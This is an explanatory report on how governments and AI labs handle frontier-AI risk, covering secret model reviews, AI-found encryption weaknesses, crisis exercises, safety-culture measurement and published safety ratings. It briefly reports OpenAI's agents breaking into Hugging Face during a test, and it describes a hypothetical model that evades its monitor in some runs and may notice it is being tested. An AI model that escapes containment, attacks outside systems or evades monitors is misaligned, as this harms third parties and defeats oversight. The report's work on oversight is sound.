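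The chairs warned that scanning the frontier was "nobody's job" in the office. Incentives like those in the labs help to explain this. The office gets complaints about late replies to developers but not about trends that no one has noticed yet.

None of the three is independent in the way an accident board is, because each belongs to an institution that also wants AI companies to prosper. The British science ministry, for example, has signed agreements with OpenAI and Anthropic about using AI in public services and supporting growth. Officials can still report honestly, but a minister who has just announced a lab's new London office may not want to hear that the lab's latest model is dangerous.

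In the United States, a fourth body, the National Security Agency (NSA), may matter more than the account so far suggests. VandeHei (2026) reports in the Axios article *The NSA's secret scramble to slow down AI* that the agency, which makes and breaks codes for the American government, examines unreleased models more thoroughly than the public knew, and that the administration has rejected or pulled back several of them. VandeHei compares this to a secret regulatory regime and considers the NSA the only federal agency able to test top models properly.

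### The cryptography warnings

The NSA's role became public because of a discovery about encryption. Encryption protects information such as bank logins and private messages, and relies on mathematical problems that are easy to set but extremely hard to solve. A future quantum computer could solve some of the problems used now, so standards bodies have approved "post-quantum" methods based on different mathematics.

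VandeHei reports that Anthropic, OpenAI and, to a lesser extent, Google told the NSA and the Center for AI Standards and Innovation that their models were progressing much faster than expected on mathematics that could help break encryption. Private talks had been under way since the summer. The companies had not broken encryption, but thought they plausibly could with enough computing power. The administration asked them to pause the work, partly because intelligence officials feared that China might steal it. It is unclear whether all the companies paused.

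The public learned of this over six days. *The world is not ending* (Caputo, Pantazi and Kay, 2026) describes the rollout as chaotic.

| Date | What labs and officials did |
|---|---|
| 30 November | Anthropic published a theoretical attack on the type of mathematics behind the new post-quantum standards. Outside cryptographers judged it impractical. |
| 2 December | The NSA told operators of the most sensitive American networks to speed up their move to post-quantum encryption. Eight technology companies backed it. |
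| 3 December | The NCSC confirmed a separate discovery about encryption in current use. |
| 5 December | Anthropic and OpenAI acknowledged that their researchers had found weaknesses in such encryption. |

The two discoveries were easy to confuse because the NSA gave no details of the second and issued its warning two days after Anthropic published the first. The official advice also seemed contradictory. *Feds* (Matishak and Martin, 2026) reports that the NSA urged operators to "immediately accelerate" their move, on the same day that it and two other agencies described the threat as neither immediate nor widespread.

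Both pieces of advice can be right. The mathematician Michele Mosca pointed out that an organisation should worry if

*x* + *y* > *z*,

where *x* is how many years its data must stay secret, *y* is how many years it needs to change its encryption, and *z* is how many years pass before someone can break the old kind. Suppose a hospital's records must stay secret for 20 years and the change takes 5. An attack that is 15 years away is then already a problem, because a spy can copy the encrypted records today and read them later. The agencies could have prevented some confusion by explaining this.

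British officials gave clearer answers but few details. *UK cyber agency confirms new encryption threat, separate from Anthropic research* (Martin, 2026) reports that Ollie Whitehouse, the NCSC's chief technology officer, described the discovery as new and valid. Whitehouse did not expect criminals to be able to use it, and told the public not to worry about their bank accounts. The NCSC kept its 2030 deadline for the most important systems, but Whitehouse stressed that the deadline was not optional. The prime minister's office also agreed with the NSA's assessment, according to The News International's *Britain says AI advances pose encryption threat* (2026).

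The NCSC had learned of the discovery from its American partner through classified channels, and Whitehouse referred questions about who made it to the NSA. The public record does not show how far British experts checked the mathematics themselves. If they mostly relied on the NSA's account, the NCSC's agreement adds little independent confirmation.

### Speed and secrecy

In their joint statement on 5 December, Anthropic (2026) and OpenAI wrote that they had reported the weaknesses "promptly" and had consulted the government closely on what to disclose and when. They are withholding their methods and the exact dates of their discoveries, so outsiders cannot judge how prompt they were. Both companies plan to finish changing their encryption in the first half of 2027, years earlier than previously planned.

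If the talks began in the summer, the public warning took at least two months and perhaps five. That delay may have been reasonable, because officials had to check the finding and prepare guidance, and any hint about which encryption was weak would help attackers find it. VandeHei reports that the NSA published its warning sooner than the companies had expected, and that all three were pleased with its guidance. But a bank that first heard in December has lost months it could have used to start a change that takes years.

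Anthropic had been much more open in July, when it published attacks on a proposed signature scheme called HAWK and on a weakened version of a common cipher. Neither finding affected any system in use, according to Anthropic's *Discovering cryptographic weaknesses with Claude* (2026), so publishing them carried little risk. In December, publishing the method could have harmed people who could not yet protect themselves.

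Secrecy also had drawbacks. Soghoian (2026), in *Silence at NIST, Panic on X*, argues that the people best placed to explain the danger kept quiet. NIST, the standards agency responsible for civilian encryption, published one short statement late on 3 December. The statement named no algorithms, and NIST did not link to it from its home page. As Soghoian understands it, the outside experts who know the details are sworn to secrecy and would lose access to further information if they spoke.

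Other people guessed at what was affected. The chief executive of the internet company Cloudflare, who had received a briefing, advised people to assume that the two main types of encryption on the web were affected. A well-known programmer inferred a likely target from the methods that the NSA had told operators to remove, so withholding the name had not fully hidden the target. Bitcoin plunged and shares in cybersecurity companies soared. Soghoian worries most that panic will lead to a rushed upgrade that knocks out important systems.

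Many cryptographers already distrusted the NSA and regard it as an adversary, because it has secretly weakened encryption standards in the past. Soghoian asks whether the NSA already knew of these weaknesses and kept them secret to exploit them. There is no public evidence that it did. The American government has a process for deciding whether to reveal security flaws it finds, but Soghoian thinks this process favours secrecy and probably doesn't cover attacks on the mathematics behind encryption.

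VandeHei calls the government's handling "smart, proactive thinking", and much of it was. The labs reported an unwelcome finding, officials acted on it, and organisations received advice before anyone is known to have exploited the flaw. But the request to pause relied on the companies' goodwill, and those companies hold most of the facts about whether they complied. The reviews of models are secret, so if the administration has rejected several models, outsiders can't tell whether it stopped the right ones, and neither labs nor other governments can learn from its mistakes.

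A government could keep the dangerous details secret and still be more open about the process. It could say when it learned of a finding, who checked it, and when it will next review what to publish. A few independent cryptographers with access to the evidence could also confirm that the official summary is fair.

### Responses to the agent incidents

Governments had less control over the news when OpenAI's agents broke into Hugging Face, because the company that was attacked disclosed it first. The Philadelphia Inquirer (2026) reported in August that this and other breaches had led some technology and government leaders to call again for curbs on AI.

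Officials then turned to existing laws. The US Federal Trade Commission, which polices unfair and deceptive business practices, began a consumer protection inquiry in the summer and confirmed in October that it had subpoenaed OpenAI and Anthropic, CBS News reported. Later that month it demanded testimony from Anthropic's executives, according to Axios. Anthropic said the inquiry could bring significant costs and change how it designs its models. On 16 November California sued OpenAI, alleging that the attack was a foreseeable result of inadequate safeguards, the Los Angeles Times reported.

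The European Commission asked both companies how they contain and test their models. On 4 December Reuters, citing Bloomberg, reported that the Commission planned to open formal investigations as soon as that month. The Next Web reported that some lawyers argue the AI Act exempts research, which could put tests of unreleased models outside its scope. If they are right, the EU's strongest powers would apply only after the stage at which these agents escaped.

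Subpoenas can force a company to produce records it would rather withhold, which METR could not do. They also change what companies volunteer, because a frank admission that staff missed early signals may help other labs but also help a plaintiff suing the company. Company lawyers will recognise that risk before the next incident. No AI investigator can promise, as aviation's accident board can, that its conclusions will stay out of such lawsuits.

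Britain has tried to centralise its decisions about AI. On 30 November the prime minister, Andy Burnham, announced a new Cabinet committee on AI and said he would chair it. He also called for an international agreement that humans must always keep control of AI. The committee might reduce some of the problems of divided authority, because a prime minister can settle disputes between a ministry that wants investment and an agency that wants caution. But Britain also had an emergency committee in February 2020, and having a committee is not enough. The new one will need a prime minister who attends, advisers who disagree with each other, and someone who can bring it bad news between meetings.

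### What crisis exercises have found

Governments can rehearse decisions about frontier AI. In June 2024 the US Cybersecurity and Infrastructure Security Agency (CISA) held the first federal exercise with industry on an AI security incident. More than 50 specialists from government and companies spent four hours working out how they would respond. After a second exercise, CISA published a guide to what companies should report and how officials would share it. The guide is voluntary, so it helps most with companies that are already willing to share information.

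RAND, a research organisation, ran a harder scenario in which players in the roles of senior American officials faced a wave of cyberattacks without knowing whether a hostile state, terrorists or an AI system outside anyone's control was responsible. Their preferred response depended heavily on who was responsible. Threats might deter a state, but it is unclear whom to threaten if the attacker is an AI system. The exercise suggested that officials need fast technical analysis and plans they can use before they know who is attacking. Even OpenAI took days to find out that its own agents had carried out the Hugging Face attack.

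Intelligence Rising, the longest-running series of games, simulates the years before a crisis, with players running governments and AI companies. *Strategic Insights from Simulation Gaming of AI Race Dynamics* (2024), by Ross Gruetzemacher, Shahar Avin and colleagues, describes 43 sessions. Races between players repeatedly made the simulated world less stable, and avoiding catastrophe usually required cooperation between rivals. The people who ran the games also wrote the rules and drew these lessons from their own observations, so the results partly reflect what they already believed about AI. Players also know they can't lose an election over their decisions.

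Exercises are better at revealing practical gaps, such as a missing phone number or two agencies that each expect the other to act. They can reveal these gaps even when the scenario isn't very realistic, but this helps only if someone fixes the gaps afterwards, which Britain mostly failed to do after Cygnus. A government could publish each exercise's recommendations, with a named official and a deadline for each, so that Parliament or Congress can ask a year later which are unfinished.

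## How culture is measured and what the measures predict

The UK Covid-19 Inquiry spent years questioning witnesses and reading their messages before it called the culture around Boris Johnson toxic and chaotic, which was too late to improve the decisions made during the pandemic. The board of an AI lab, or an official who oversees the lab, would want to detect a bad culture before it contributes to a disaster.

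Researchers have mostly measured safety climate, a narrower concept than culture, which is how employees perceive their organisation's safety policies, procedures and practices. Zohar and Luria (2005) stress that the practices that count are the ones managers actually follow, which may differ from the ones they have formally declared. Climate is easier to ask about than the basic assumptions Schein described, because people rarely notice that they hold those assumptions.

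### What each method can show

| Method | What it can show | What it can miss |
|---|---|---|
| Anonymous staff survey | How opinions differ between teams and change over time | The reasons for them, and anything nobody thought to ask about |
| Interviews and focus groups | Reasons, examples and surprises | Views that people won't share with a stranger or in front of colleagues |
| Watching meetings | Who speaks, and what happens to an objection | Deals made beforehand, and how people behave without an observer |
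| Reading documents | What people knew and approved, and when | Anything nobody wrote down |
| Behavioural traces, such as reports filed and closed | What people did, whatever they say about it | Problems nobody reported, and whether closing a report fixed anything |

Survey scores and counts of closed reports can look good even when managers often change nothing. Suppose that in the tester's lab, 85 per cent of staff say in a survey that they feel comfortable reporting a safety problem, and the lab's records show that staff filed 40 reports last quarter and managers closed 38. An auditor then reads ten of the closed reports and finds that in six, a manager wrote "risk accepted" and changed nothing. The number of reports is also ambiguous because it can rise when people become more open, as Edmondson's hospital study showed.

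Serious assessments therefore combine methods. The Financial Reporting Council's *Leeds Building Society* describes how a British lender's internal auditors could mostly use standard audit tests to check its formal processes and incentives. To find out what staff believed, they had to talk in confidence to about 200 of them, 15 per cent of the workforce, from the board down to the branches. *I Asked 30,000 People in the Nuclear Industry About Safety Culture* describes a six-year project that combined a survey with interviews of managers and focus groups of workers.

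### From individual answers to a group score

The average of a group's answers tells us little about a shared climate if its members disagree. Researchers often check this with an agreement index:

agreement = 1 − observed variance / chance variance.

Chance variance is the variance we would see if people picked their answers at random, with every answer equally likely. On a scale from 1 to *A* it is (*A*² − 1)/12, so on a five-point scale it is 2. Suppose five testers respond to "My manager would delay a launch for a safety problem" with 3, 4, 4, 4 and 5. Their average is 4, and the squared differences from it add up to 2. Dividing by 4, one less than the number of testers, gives an observed variance of 0.5, so the agreement is 1 − 0.5/2 = 0.75. Researchers commonly want at least 0.70 before they treat an average as a group score.

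That threshold is easier to meet than it looks, because many people avoid the bottom of the scale out of politeness. Even strangers' answers would therefore vary less than random ones. If the chance variance is really 1, the testers' agreement is only 0.5.

A large majority can also hide a small group with a very different view. In a lab of 1,000 people, suppose 950 answer 5 and all 50 members of the safety team answer 2. The average is 4.85 and the agreement is 0.79, so the lab passes, although the people who know most about the danger think their manager would launch anyway. Zohar and Luria found that groups in the same organisation can differ considerably, because supervisors have some freedom in how they balance safety against production. So a lab should report scores by team as well as overall. In a team of six, though, people may reasonably worry that their boss will guess who gave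 which answer.

### Do better scores go with fewer accidents?

An early review for the US Nuclear Regulatory Commission (NRC) found a widespread belief that safety culture mattered, but concluded that researchers still had to identify reliable indicators of it. The best attempt since then in the nuclear industry is Morrow, Koves and Barnes's *Exploring the relationship between safety culture and safety performance* (2014). Two of them worked for the NRC and one for the institute that American nuclear operators founded after Three Mile Island.

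In the summer of 2010, Morrow and colleagues surveyed staff at 63 nuclear sites, 97 per cent of those operating in the United States. They invited about 100 randomly chosen people per site, and 2,876 people gave usable answers. Respondents rated 110 statements, such as "At this station, nuclear safety takes priority over production goals", on a seven-point scale. The researchers dropped 50 for reasons such as confusing wording or repetition. They then compared each site's average on the other 60 with 11 measures of its performance in 2010 and the same measures in 2011.

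People at the same site disagreed a lot. The published figures imply that only about 6 per cent of the variation in overall scores was between sites, and the rest was between colleagues at the same site. But with around 46 respondents per site, the site averages were stable enough to compare.

A correlation runs from −1 to 1, and here a negative value means that sites with better scores had less trouble. Of the 22 correlations with the overall score, 13 were statistically significant, ranging from −0.26 to −0.45. Chance alone would produce about one significant correlation. For example, sites with better scores had fewer unplanned reactor shutdowns in the same year (−0.37) and in the next (−0.27).

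These correlations are useful but modest. With a correlation of −0.3, about 60 per cent of the sites in the worse half for culture would also be in the worse half for performance, compared with 50 per cent if the two were unrelated. An inspector who visited only the worse half for culture would miss about 40 per cent of the worse performers.

Some of the correlations may also be inflated, because several of the performance measures depend on inspectors' judgements, including whether a fault had a cause related to culture. Staff and inspectors were therefore partly describing the same thing. This is less of a problem for shutdowns, which are easy to count.

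The overall score had no significant correlation with the rate of workplace accidents in either year. That rate counts injuries that keep people off work, which may have little to do with how carefully staff run a reactor. Deepwater Horizon's owner, for example, had a good overall incident rate despite the blowout on that rig.

Some survey questions predicted much more than others. Nearly everyone strongly agreed with statements about their own responsibility, such as "It is my responsibility to raise nuclear safety concerns". Answers to this group of questions averaged 6.54 out of 7 and predicted very little. Answers about whether people at the site had a questioning attitude predicted more. The NRC received more safety complaints about sites where staff saw less of this attitude, both in the same year (correlation −0.41) and the next (−0.48). A survey of an AI lab should therefore ask people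 more about their colleagues and managers than about themselves.

Studies in other industries have found correlations of a similar size. *Workplace Safety* (Christian, Bradley and colleagues, 2009) combined 90 studies of workplaces from hospitals to steel mills. Across 13 results covering 421 groups, the correlation between a group's climate and its accidents and injuries was −0.39. In studies of individuals, it was only −0.14.

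Among groups, the correlation between workplace ratings and accidents was stronger when the accident figures came from medical or official records (−0.42) than when staff reported their own (−0.21). We would expect the reverse if the correlation arose because gloomy people both rate their workplace badly and remember more accidents. But only two results used groups' own reports, so the comparison is weak.

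### Does a good climate prevent accidents?

Most of the studies that Christian and colleagues combined measured climate and safety at about the same time, so they can't show which came first. Beus, Payne and colleagues (2010), in *Safety Climate and Injuries*, separated studies that counted injuries before the survey from those that counted them afterwards. A group's climate had a correlation of −0.29 with earlier injuries and −0.24 with later ones, so injuries predicted climate slightly better than climate predicted injuries.

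The difference is too small to mean much. Each estimate rests on about ten results, their margins of error overlap, and Beus and colleagues call the difference very small. An earlier meta-analysis by Sharon Clarke found the opposite order, though it mixed scores for groups with scores for individuals. Beus and colleagues also found the opposite order for one part of climate, whether workers think managers are committed to safety. This perception had a correlation of −0.30 with later injuries and −0.22 with earlier ones.

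The link between safety climate and accidents runs in both directions. A poor climate may lead to accidents, and an accident may lower people's opinion of the climate. A tight budget or old equipment could also cause both. Experiments can help separate these explanations. In 2002 Dov Zohar reported one in which some supervisors received weekly feedback on how often they talked to their workers about safety. Minor injuries fell and climate scores rose in their groups. This is better evidence of cause than any of the correlations, but minor injuries and front-line supervision are very different from a chief executive's decision to release a model.

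If past accidents affect survey answers, a lab that has been lucky will tend to get good scores. If OpenAI had surveyed its staff in June 2026, they would probably have rated its safety higher than they would have in August, after the break-in at Hugging Face, even though the activity that led to the break-in had already begun in May. Scores could also fall after such an incident even while the lab is improving.

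Beus and colleagues also found that a survey predicted injuries less well as the period after it grew longer, so old results deserve little weight. They warn against asking how dangerous the job is, as many climate surveys do. Such questions strengthen a survey's link with injuries, but firefighting is dangerous however well the managers behave. Similarly, a team that tests whether a model can help to build a weapon will report more danger than the billing department, whichever team is better managed.

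### How nuclear and bank regulators use these measures

The NRC gets much of its evidence from faults. At the time of Morrow's study, inspectors who found a fault could record what had contributed most to it, such as poor control of work. Four findings with the same contributor within 12 months counted as a pattern, and the NRC then considered whether the plant was doing enough about it. This method doesn't rely on what people say about themselves, but inspectors still have to interpret each fault.

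The NRC has been more hesitant about culture itself. Lochbaum (2014), in *NRC and Safety Culture*, complained that the NRC's 2011 policy statement praises a positive safety culture without requiring plants to have one. The Union of Concerned Scientists' *The Nuclear Regulatory Commission and Safety Culture* (2017) adds that, in surveys, an unacceptably high share of the NRC's own employees feared reprisals. An agency that assesses AI labs could have the same problem, so it should survey its own employees too.

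Teams from the International Atomic Energy Agency visit nuclear plants to watch operations, read documents, interview and survey staff, and examine past decisions. Wasil, Clymer and colleagues (2024), in *Affirmative safety*, suggest that AI developers could have to provide similar evidence, or get "sufficiently high scores" from independent assessors. The evidence would be valuable, but it is hard to say what score is high enough. Morrow and colleagues point out that nobody has established a threshold for a healthy culture, and that organisations with quite different cultures may be equally safe. A pass mark would also change how staff answer, because if a lab's permission to release models depended on its score, employees with shares in the company could lose money by being honest.

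The Dutch central bank, De Nederlandsche Bank (DNB), went further than most regulators by sending examiners into boardrooms. DNB (2023) says it began supervising behaviour and culture in 2011, and VoxEU describes it as the first supervisor in the world to treat them as risk factors. DNB's *Methods for supervising behaviour and culture* mentions roughly 30 early reviews of banks, insurers and pension funds.

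DNB's *Supervision of Behaviour & Culture* (2015) describes a board meeting that its examiners attended. The chief executive and the finance chief whispered to each other while the chairman was speaking. The chief executive sat an arm's length from the table with folded arms, and another director kept looking out of the window. The examiners suspected a lack of trust, and after the meeting every board member admitted to it. The admission is much better evidence than the behaviour they observed, but the examiners might not have known to ask if they hadn't seen the meeting.

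De Nederlandsche Bank (DNB), the Dutch central bank, looks for cultural patterns that could lead to bad decisions, such as a dominant chief executive whom nobody challenges, and expects the board to deal with them. It does not prescribe one right culture. The Financial Reporting Council's *De Nederlandsche Bank* notes that supervisors spend less time on how culture develops lower down in the organisation. An examiner who took this approach at an AI lab might learn a lot about how the board handles warnings but miss a team lead who never passes them on.

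It is hard to tell how well DNB's approach works. DNB's *Moving from reflex to reflection* (2023) concluded that much had improved, although directors still needed to spend more time on reflection. But DNB was judging the effects of its own work, and it had examined most of the 19 banks covered because it was already worried about them, so they may be unlike other banks. DNB's chair of supervision, Steven Maijoor, is wary of concentrating too much on culture. "Ultimately, this is about behaviors," he says in Starling Insights' *Supervisors on Supervision*.

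In 2017 Australia's financial intelligence agency sued Commonwealth Bank over failures that included more than 50,000 late reports of large cash transactions. The Australian Prudential Regulation Authority (APRA) appointed a panel of three to examine the bank's governance, culture and accountability. In 2018 the panel reported that continued financial success had "dulled the senses" of the bank. Staff trusted each other and worked together pleasantly, so the bank might well have scored very highly on a teamwork survey, but these same qualities had made staff less willing to challenge one another.

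APRA made the bank hold an extra A$1 billion of capital until it had fixed the problems, which gave it a strong reason to act. An independent reviewer reported regularly on its progress, and APRA removed half the requirement in 2020 and the rest in 2022. But a reviewer can more easily verify that a bank has set up a new committee than that people now speak up in it.

APRA also had 36 other financial institutions assess themselves against the panel's findings. Many boards rated their own performance well while listing serious weaknesses elsewhere in the organisation. Global Relay's *How bank supervisors can better address behavior and culture* contrasts such self-assessments, which a regulator can collect without visiting the firm, with on-site reviews like DNB's. Self-assessments let a regulator cover far more firms, but the boards' favourable view of themselves is a good reason to review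 some firms on site.

### Can a questionnaire measure culture at all?

Schein doubted that surveys could measure an organisation's culture. He argued that a researcher who designs a survey doesn't yet know which assumptions matter in that organisation, and so can't know what to ask. He preferred to have a group of members discuss where their behaviour conflicted with their stated values. In 2007 the Dutch safety researcher Frank Guldenmund concluded that questionnaires mostly capture employees' general opinion of management and don't reach the core of a safety culture.

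They are probably right about basic assumptions. If everyone at a lab takes a launch for granted, nobody will think to ask about it in a survey. But opinions of management can still be useful, since perceived management commitment was among the best predictors of injuries in Beus and colleagues' analysis.

An assessment can also find something alarming even if no one has agreed on what culture is. In January 2005, consultants who had surveyed and interviewed workers at BP's Texas City refinery reported that they had never seen a site where so many felt they could die that day. Two months later, an explosion there killed 15 people. The consultants had measured the workers' fear adequately, but the refinery did not act on it in time.

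### The trouble with having only a few labs

Nobody has shown that any measure of culture predicts safety at AI labs, and a comparison between labs could hardly show it. To have an 80 per cent chance of detecting a correlation *r* at the usual 5 per cent significance level, a study needs about

*n* = ((1.96 + 0.84) / artanh *r*)² + 3

organisations, where artanh is the inverse hyperbolic tangent. For *r* = 0.3 this gives 85. A study of 13 offshore oil and gas installations, which Morrow and colleagues cite, found correlations in the expected direction but could not distinguish them from chance.

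A study of five labs would have an 80 per cent chance of detecting a link between culture and safety only if the true correlation were about 0.96. If it were 0.3, there would be roughly a one in three chance that labs with better cultures would appear more dangerous. With all twelve companies that METR counted as having a frontier safety policy, the correlation would still have to be about 0.73 for the same chance of detection. Labs also have few serious accidents to compare.

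Fast growth makes it hard to follow even one lab over time. Suppose a lab's 1,000 employees rate its culture at an average of 3.8 out of 5. Over the next year, 150 of them leave and 1,150 people join. The 850 who stayed now rate it at 3.6, but the newcomers rate it at 4.2. The average rises to 3.9, although the employees who have been there longest have become more worried. A lab should therefore report separate results for people who took part in both surveys, and ask those who leave about their reasons.

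Managers can also influence the answers without telling anyone to lie. Reminding a team a week before the survey that regulators will see the results may be enough. One example of a healthy risk culture in the EU code of practice is that staff report in anonymous surveys that they are comfortable raising concerns, know which channels to use, and are familiar with the company's safety framework. A company that writes its own questions could easily get this result. The result would be more convincing if an outsider chose the questions and the participants, and published the response rate.

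A lab can learn more from a culture survey by comparing the results with what happens inside the lab. The Energy Facility Contractors Group's *Interpretive Guide* (2023) describes an American energy contractor that ran the same survey in 2017 and 2020 and compared the changes with its performance data. Two surveys three years apart can't show what caused a change, but an AI lab could survey its staff every quarter and track things that happen often, such as how long reported faults stay open.

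A lab with 85 teams could also run an experiment by giving half of them, chosen at random, a direct line to the head of safety for warnings, and seeing whether those teams report faults sooner and their managers fix them faster. It couldn't test the effect of its executives this way, because every team has the same ones.

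## Assessing an AI developer or a government agency

Too few labs exist to show that any measure of culture predicts which will have an accident. An assessor can still compare what each lab has promised in writing, and check what its staff did when they faced a real decision. Written promises are much easier to obtain, so published ratings of AI companies rely on them heavily.

### Grading the written promises

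One of the most detailed ratings is *Evaluating AI Providers' Frontier Safety Frameworks*, which the non-profit SaferAI published in December 2025. It grades the frameworks of twelve companies against 65 weighted criteria adapted from risk management in industries such as aviation and nuclear power. The criteria cover four equally weighted areas: how a company identifies risks, how it decides which ones are acceptable, how it reduces them, and who governs the process.

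A company scored 0 per cent on a criterion if its framework didn't mention the subject, and 100 per cent if it met the highest possible standard. A company earned less for writing "we may consider" a measure than for promising to take it. One researcher scored the governance criteria and another scored the rest. Two colleagues then reviewed all 780 scores, and SaferAI published its reasons for each.

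Overall scores ranged from 8 per cent for Cohere to 34 per cent for Anthropic, with a median of 18. OpenAI scored 33, but the one-point gap means little, because a company gets 25 or 50 per cent on a single criterion depending on whether the assessor thinks its framework addresses the subject "partially" or "moderately".

SaferAI also calculated a "peer ceiling", the score a company would get if it matched the best of the twelve on every criterion. The ceiling was 54 per cent, three times the median score, so most companies could score much higher by adopting practices that others already use.

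Random error also tends to inflate the highest of twelve scores. If all twelve companies deserved the same score and each grade had a random error with a standard deviation of 10 points, the highest would be about 16 points too high on average. The gap between the median and the ceiling is 36 points, so errors of that size would explain less than half of it.

Governance had the highest ceiling, at 75 per cent, but a median of only 20 per cent. SaferAI suggests that companies could borrow more governance practices from older industries, whereas good methods for analysing the risks of frontier AI may not exist yet. Ten of the twelve companies scored at least 50 per cent for explaining how they decide whether to develop or release a model. Scores were much lower for who checks that decision, with seven companies, for example, scoring zero for internal audit.

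NVIDIA scored highest for risk culture, at 75 per cent. Its framework describes regular safety drills and interviews with engineers about early signs of risk. Anthropic scored 50 per cent, mainly for compulsory security training. On a separate criterion about speaking up, Anthropic and G42, an Emirati company, each scored 90 per cent, largely because they promise staff an anonymous way to report breaches.

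SaferAI acknowledges that companies may not keep their commitments. xAI scored 50 per cent for risk culture and 75 per cent for speaking up, yet it released its Grok 4 model without a model card, the document that normally reports a model's test results. It had promised in its framework to share such results. A careful lab that writes little would score badly. A company can also earn points for having a threshold so high that nothing would reach it.

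SaferAI disclosed that it had helped write the framework of G42, which came third in the ranking. It graded Anthropic's May 2025 policy, which the company has since replaced. SaferAI updated its ratings in July 2026.

### Grading conduct as well

The Future of Life Institute's *AI Safety Index* (2026) uses a wider range of evidence. The institute campaigns to reduce extreme risks from technology, and published the index's fourth edition in July. Its staff gathered lawsuits, news reports, safety test results and other evidence on nine companies under 37 indicators. Seven outside experts then graded the companies from A to F, each covering up to six areas that matched their expertise. Each expert decided how to weight the indicators, and the institute averaged the grades.

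Anthropic came first with a C+. Z.ai and Alibaba Cloud each got a D−, and DeepSeek and Mistral failed. The five companies that also appear in SaferAI's study did as follows:

| Company | SaferAI, overall | SaferAI, governance | Index, overall | Index, governance |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Anthropic | 34% | 49% | C+ | B |
| OpenAI | 33% | 35% | C | C |
| Meta | 21% | 15% | D+ | D+ |
| Google DeepMind | 20% | 12% | C | C− |
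| xAI | 16% | 16% | F | F |

The two ratings agree on the top two companies, but they are not independent, because the institute used SaferAI's indicators and evidence for one of its six areas. They disagree about Meta and Google DeepMind. SaferAI says a similar disagreement with an earlier edition arose because Meta's framework makes firmer commitments, while other ratings also count research and model cards.

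The letter grades make small differences look large. Anthropic's average was 2.66 and a B− starts at 2.7, so eWeek's headline, *No Major AI Lab Tops C+ in 2026 AI Safety Index* (2026), depends on 0.04 of a point. OpenAI fell from a C+ to a C, but it missed the higher grade by only 0.02, and the panel had a new member. The institute keeps individual grades confidential, so outsiders can't tell how much the seven experts disagreed.

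A company can lose marks in the index if its conduct falls short of its policy. Meta's whistleblowing policy scored reasonably well, for example, but the experts marked the company down for enforcing a non-disparagement agreement.

The institute also sent the companies a 35-question survey, and five of the nine replied. OpenAI acknowledged that outside testers had finished testing the model only after many of its staff were using it. The institute recommended that OpenAI evaluate the risks of internal use before it begins. Within days, OpenAI's agents broke into Hugging Face during a test. Because it happened during a test, following the advice might not have prevented the attack, but OpenAI's candid answer had shown the experts the right part of the company to examine.

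Some indicators reward agreement with the institute. One records whether a company completed the institute's survey, and another whether it endorsed a 2025 statement calling for a ban on developing superintelligence (AI far more capable than people) until scientists broadly agree that it is safe. A careful company could reasonably refuse to sign the statement. Axios' *AI companies retreat from safety pledges even as capabilities grow* (2026) notes that several of the experts share the institute's strong concerns about advanced AI.

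Mistral, which came last, told Axios that the approach penalises open models such as its own, because customers can add whatever safety controls they need. It also argued that letting a handful of companies decide in private what is safe would itself be a risk. The first objection has some force against tests of a model's built-in safeguards, but it doesn't explain why Mistral has not produced the safety framework it promised at a summit in Seoul in 2024.

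The Future of Life Institute concedes that it may undervalue safety culture because it focuses on practices it can observe. It also has to assume that companies' official reports are truthful.

### The EU's seven signs of a healthy culture

Measure 8.3 of the EU code of practice, in the Future of Life Institute's copy of the text, calls for developers to promote a healthy risk culture and gives seven example indicators. The code doesn't specify how to check them, so the second and third columns of the table are suggestions.

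| Sign in the code | Convincing evidence | How a developer could fake it |
|---|---|---|
| Leaders set the tone, for example by explaining the framework to staff | Randomly chosen staff can say what would stop a launch, and leaders have accepted a costly delay | A speech to the whole company |
| People can challenge decisions about risk | Written objections from before a decision, and plans that changed because of them | Easy objections with prepared answers |
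| Incentives and independence discourage excessive risk-taking | Pay contracts, and the later careers of people who delayed a launch | Replacing launch bonuses with shares |
| In anonymous surveys, staff are comfortable raising concerns, know the channels and understand the framework | An outsider's survey, with the questions and response rate | Asking only about minor concerns |
| Staff use internal channels, and managers act on reports | A random sample of reports, each traced to a repair or a good reason for doing nothing | Counting trivial reports, or closing serious ones unread |
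| Workers hear about the whistleblower policy every year | Workers can explain whom they may tell | An email that nobody opens |
| The company does not retaliate against people who tell the authorities about a risk | The pay, reviews and departures of people who did so, compared with similar colleagues | Waiting a year, then abolishing the person's job |

The code lists the seven as examples and joins them with "and/or", so a developer doesn't have to show them all and could start with one that takes little time, such as the annual email.

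Retaliation is especially hard to detect from numbers. Suppose 15 per cent of a lab's staff leave in a normal year, and 4 of the 20 people who reported a danger have left. That 20 per cent is above the normal rate, but there would be about a 35 per cent chance of at least 4 leaving even if the lab treated them like everyone else. The assessor has to read the files of the four who left and talk to them.

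The seventh sign covers only people who inform "competent authorities". A developer could meet it and still dismiss someone for speaking to a journalist or an outside evaluator, if other laws allowed it.

### What the AI Office can demand

A developer that has signed the code must give the AI Office a report on each new model by the time it puts the model on the market. The developer can't redact the report unless national security law requires it. The report includes all test results relevant to serious risks, an account of how the developer ran the tests, and any available reports from outside evaluators. If no outsider tested the model, the developer must justify that. The developer must also update the report after a serious incident or near miss that materially undermines the case for accepting the model's risks. The full report can arrive up to 15 business days late if the AI Office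 thinks the developer is acting in good faith and the developer supplies an interim report.

The report must include at least five randomly chosen samples of the model's behaviour in each relevant test, so the developer can't select only the flattering ones. But if the model in the tester's lab evades its monitor in 1.5 per cent of runs, five random runs have only a 7 per cent chance of including an evasion, compared with 95 per cent for 200 runs. The AI Office can ask for more samples and should do so in a case like this.

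Under the AI Act, the European Commission can ask any developer of a general-purpose model for documents and other information it needs to check compliance. If the answers are insufficient, it can evaluate the model itself or appoint independent experts to do so, and it can demand access to the model, including its source code. Since August 2026, it has been able to fine developers that refuse or give misleading answers.

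The act sets no standard for risk culture, and these powers don't allow the AI Office to attend a lab's meetings. The office is therefore more likely to use evidence about culture to decide which documents to request than to punish a lab for having a bad culture.

### Reconstructing one release decision

An assessor with access to a lab's records can learn a lot by choosing one decision and finding out who knew what, who objected, what changed, and who signed. Suppose the tester's lab launched its model on schedule, and an assessor has pieced together the two weeks before:

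| Days before launch | What happened | Record |
|---|---|---|
| 14 | The tester saw 3 evasions in 200 runs and noted that the model may have noticed the test | Test log |
| 12 | The team lead reported "evasion rate of 1.5 per cent" | Email |
| 10 | Someone put a green box next to "monitoring" in the launch document | Version history |
| 9 | Analysts put the chance of serious harm at 1 per cent; a colleague wrote that it was nearer 10 | Chat messages |
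| 6 | The head of safety proposed a second monitor, which would take a week to build | Minutes |
| 5 | The launch team kept the date but arranged faster alerts | Revised plan |
| 1 | The chief executive and the head of safety signed | Approval form |

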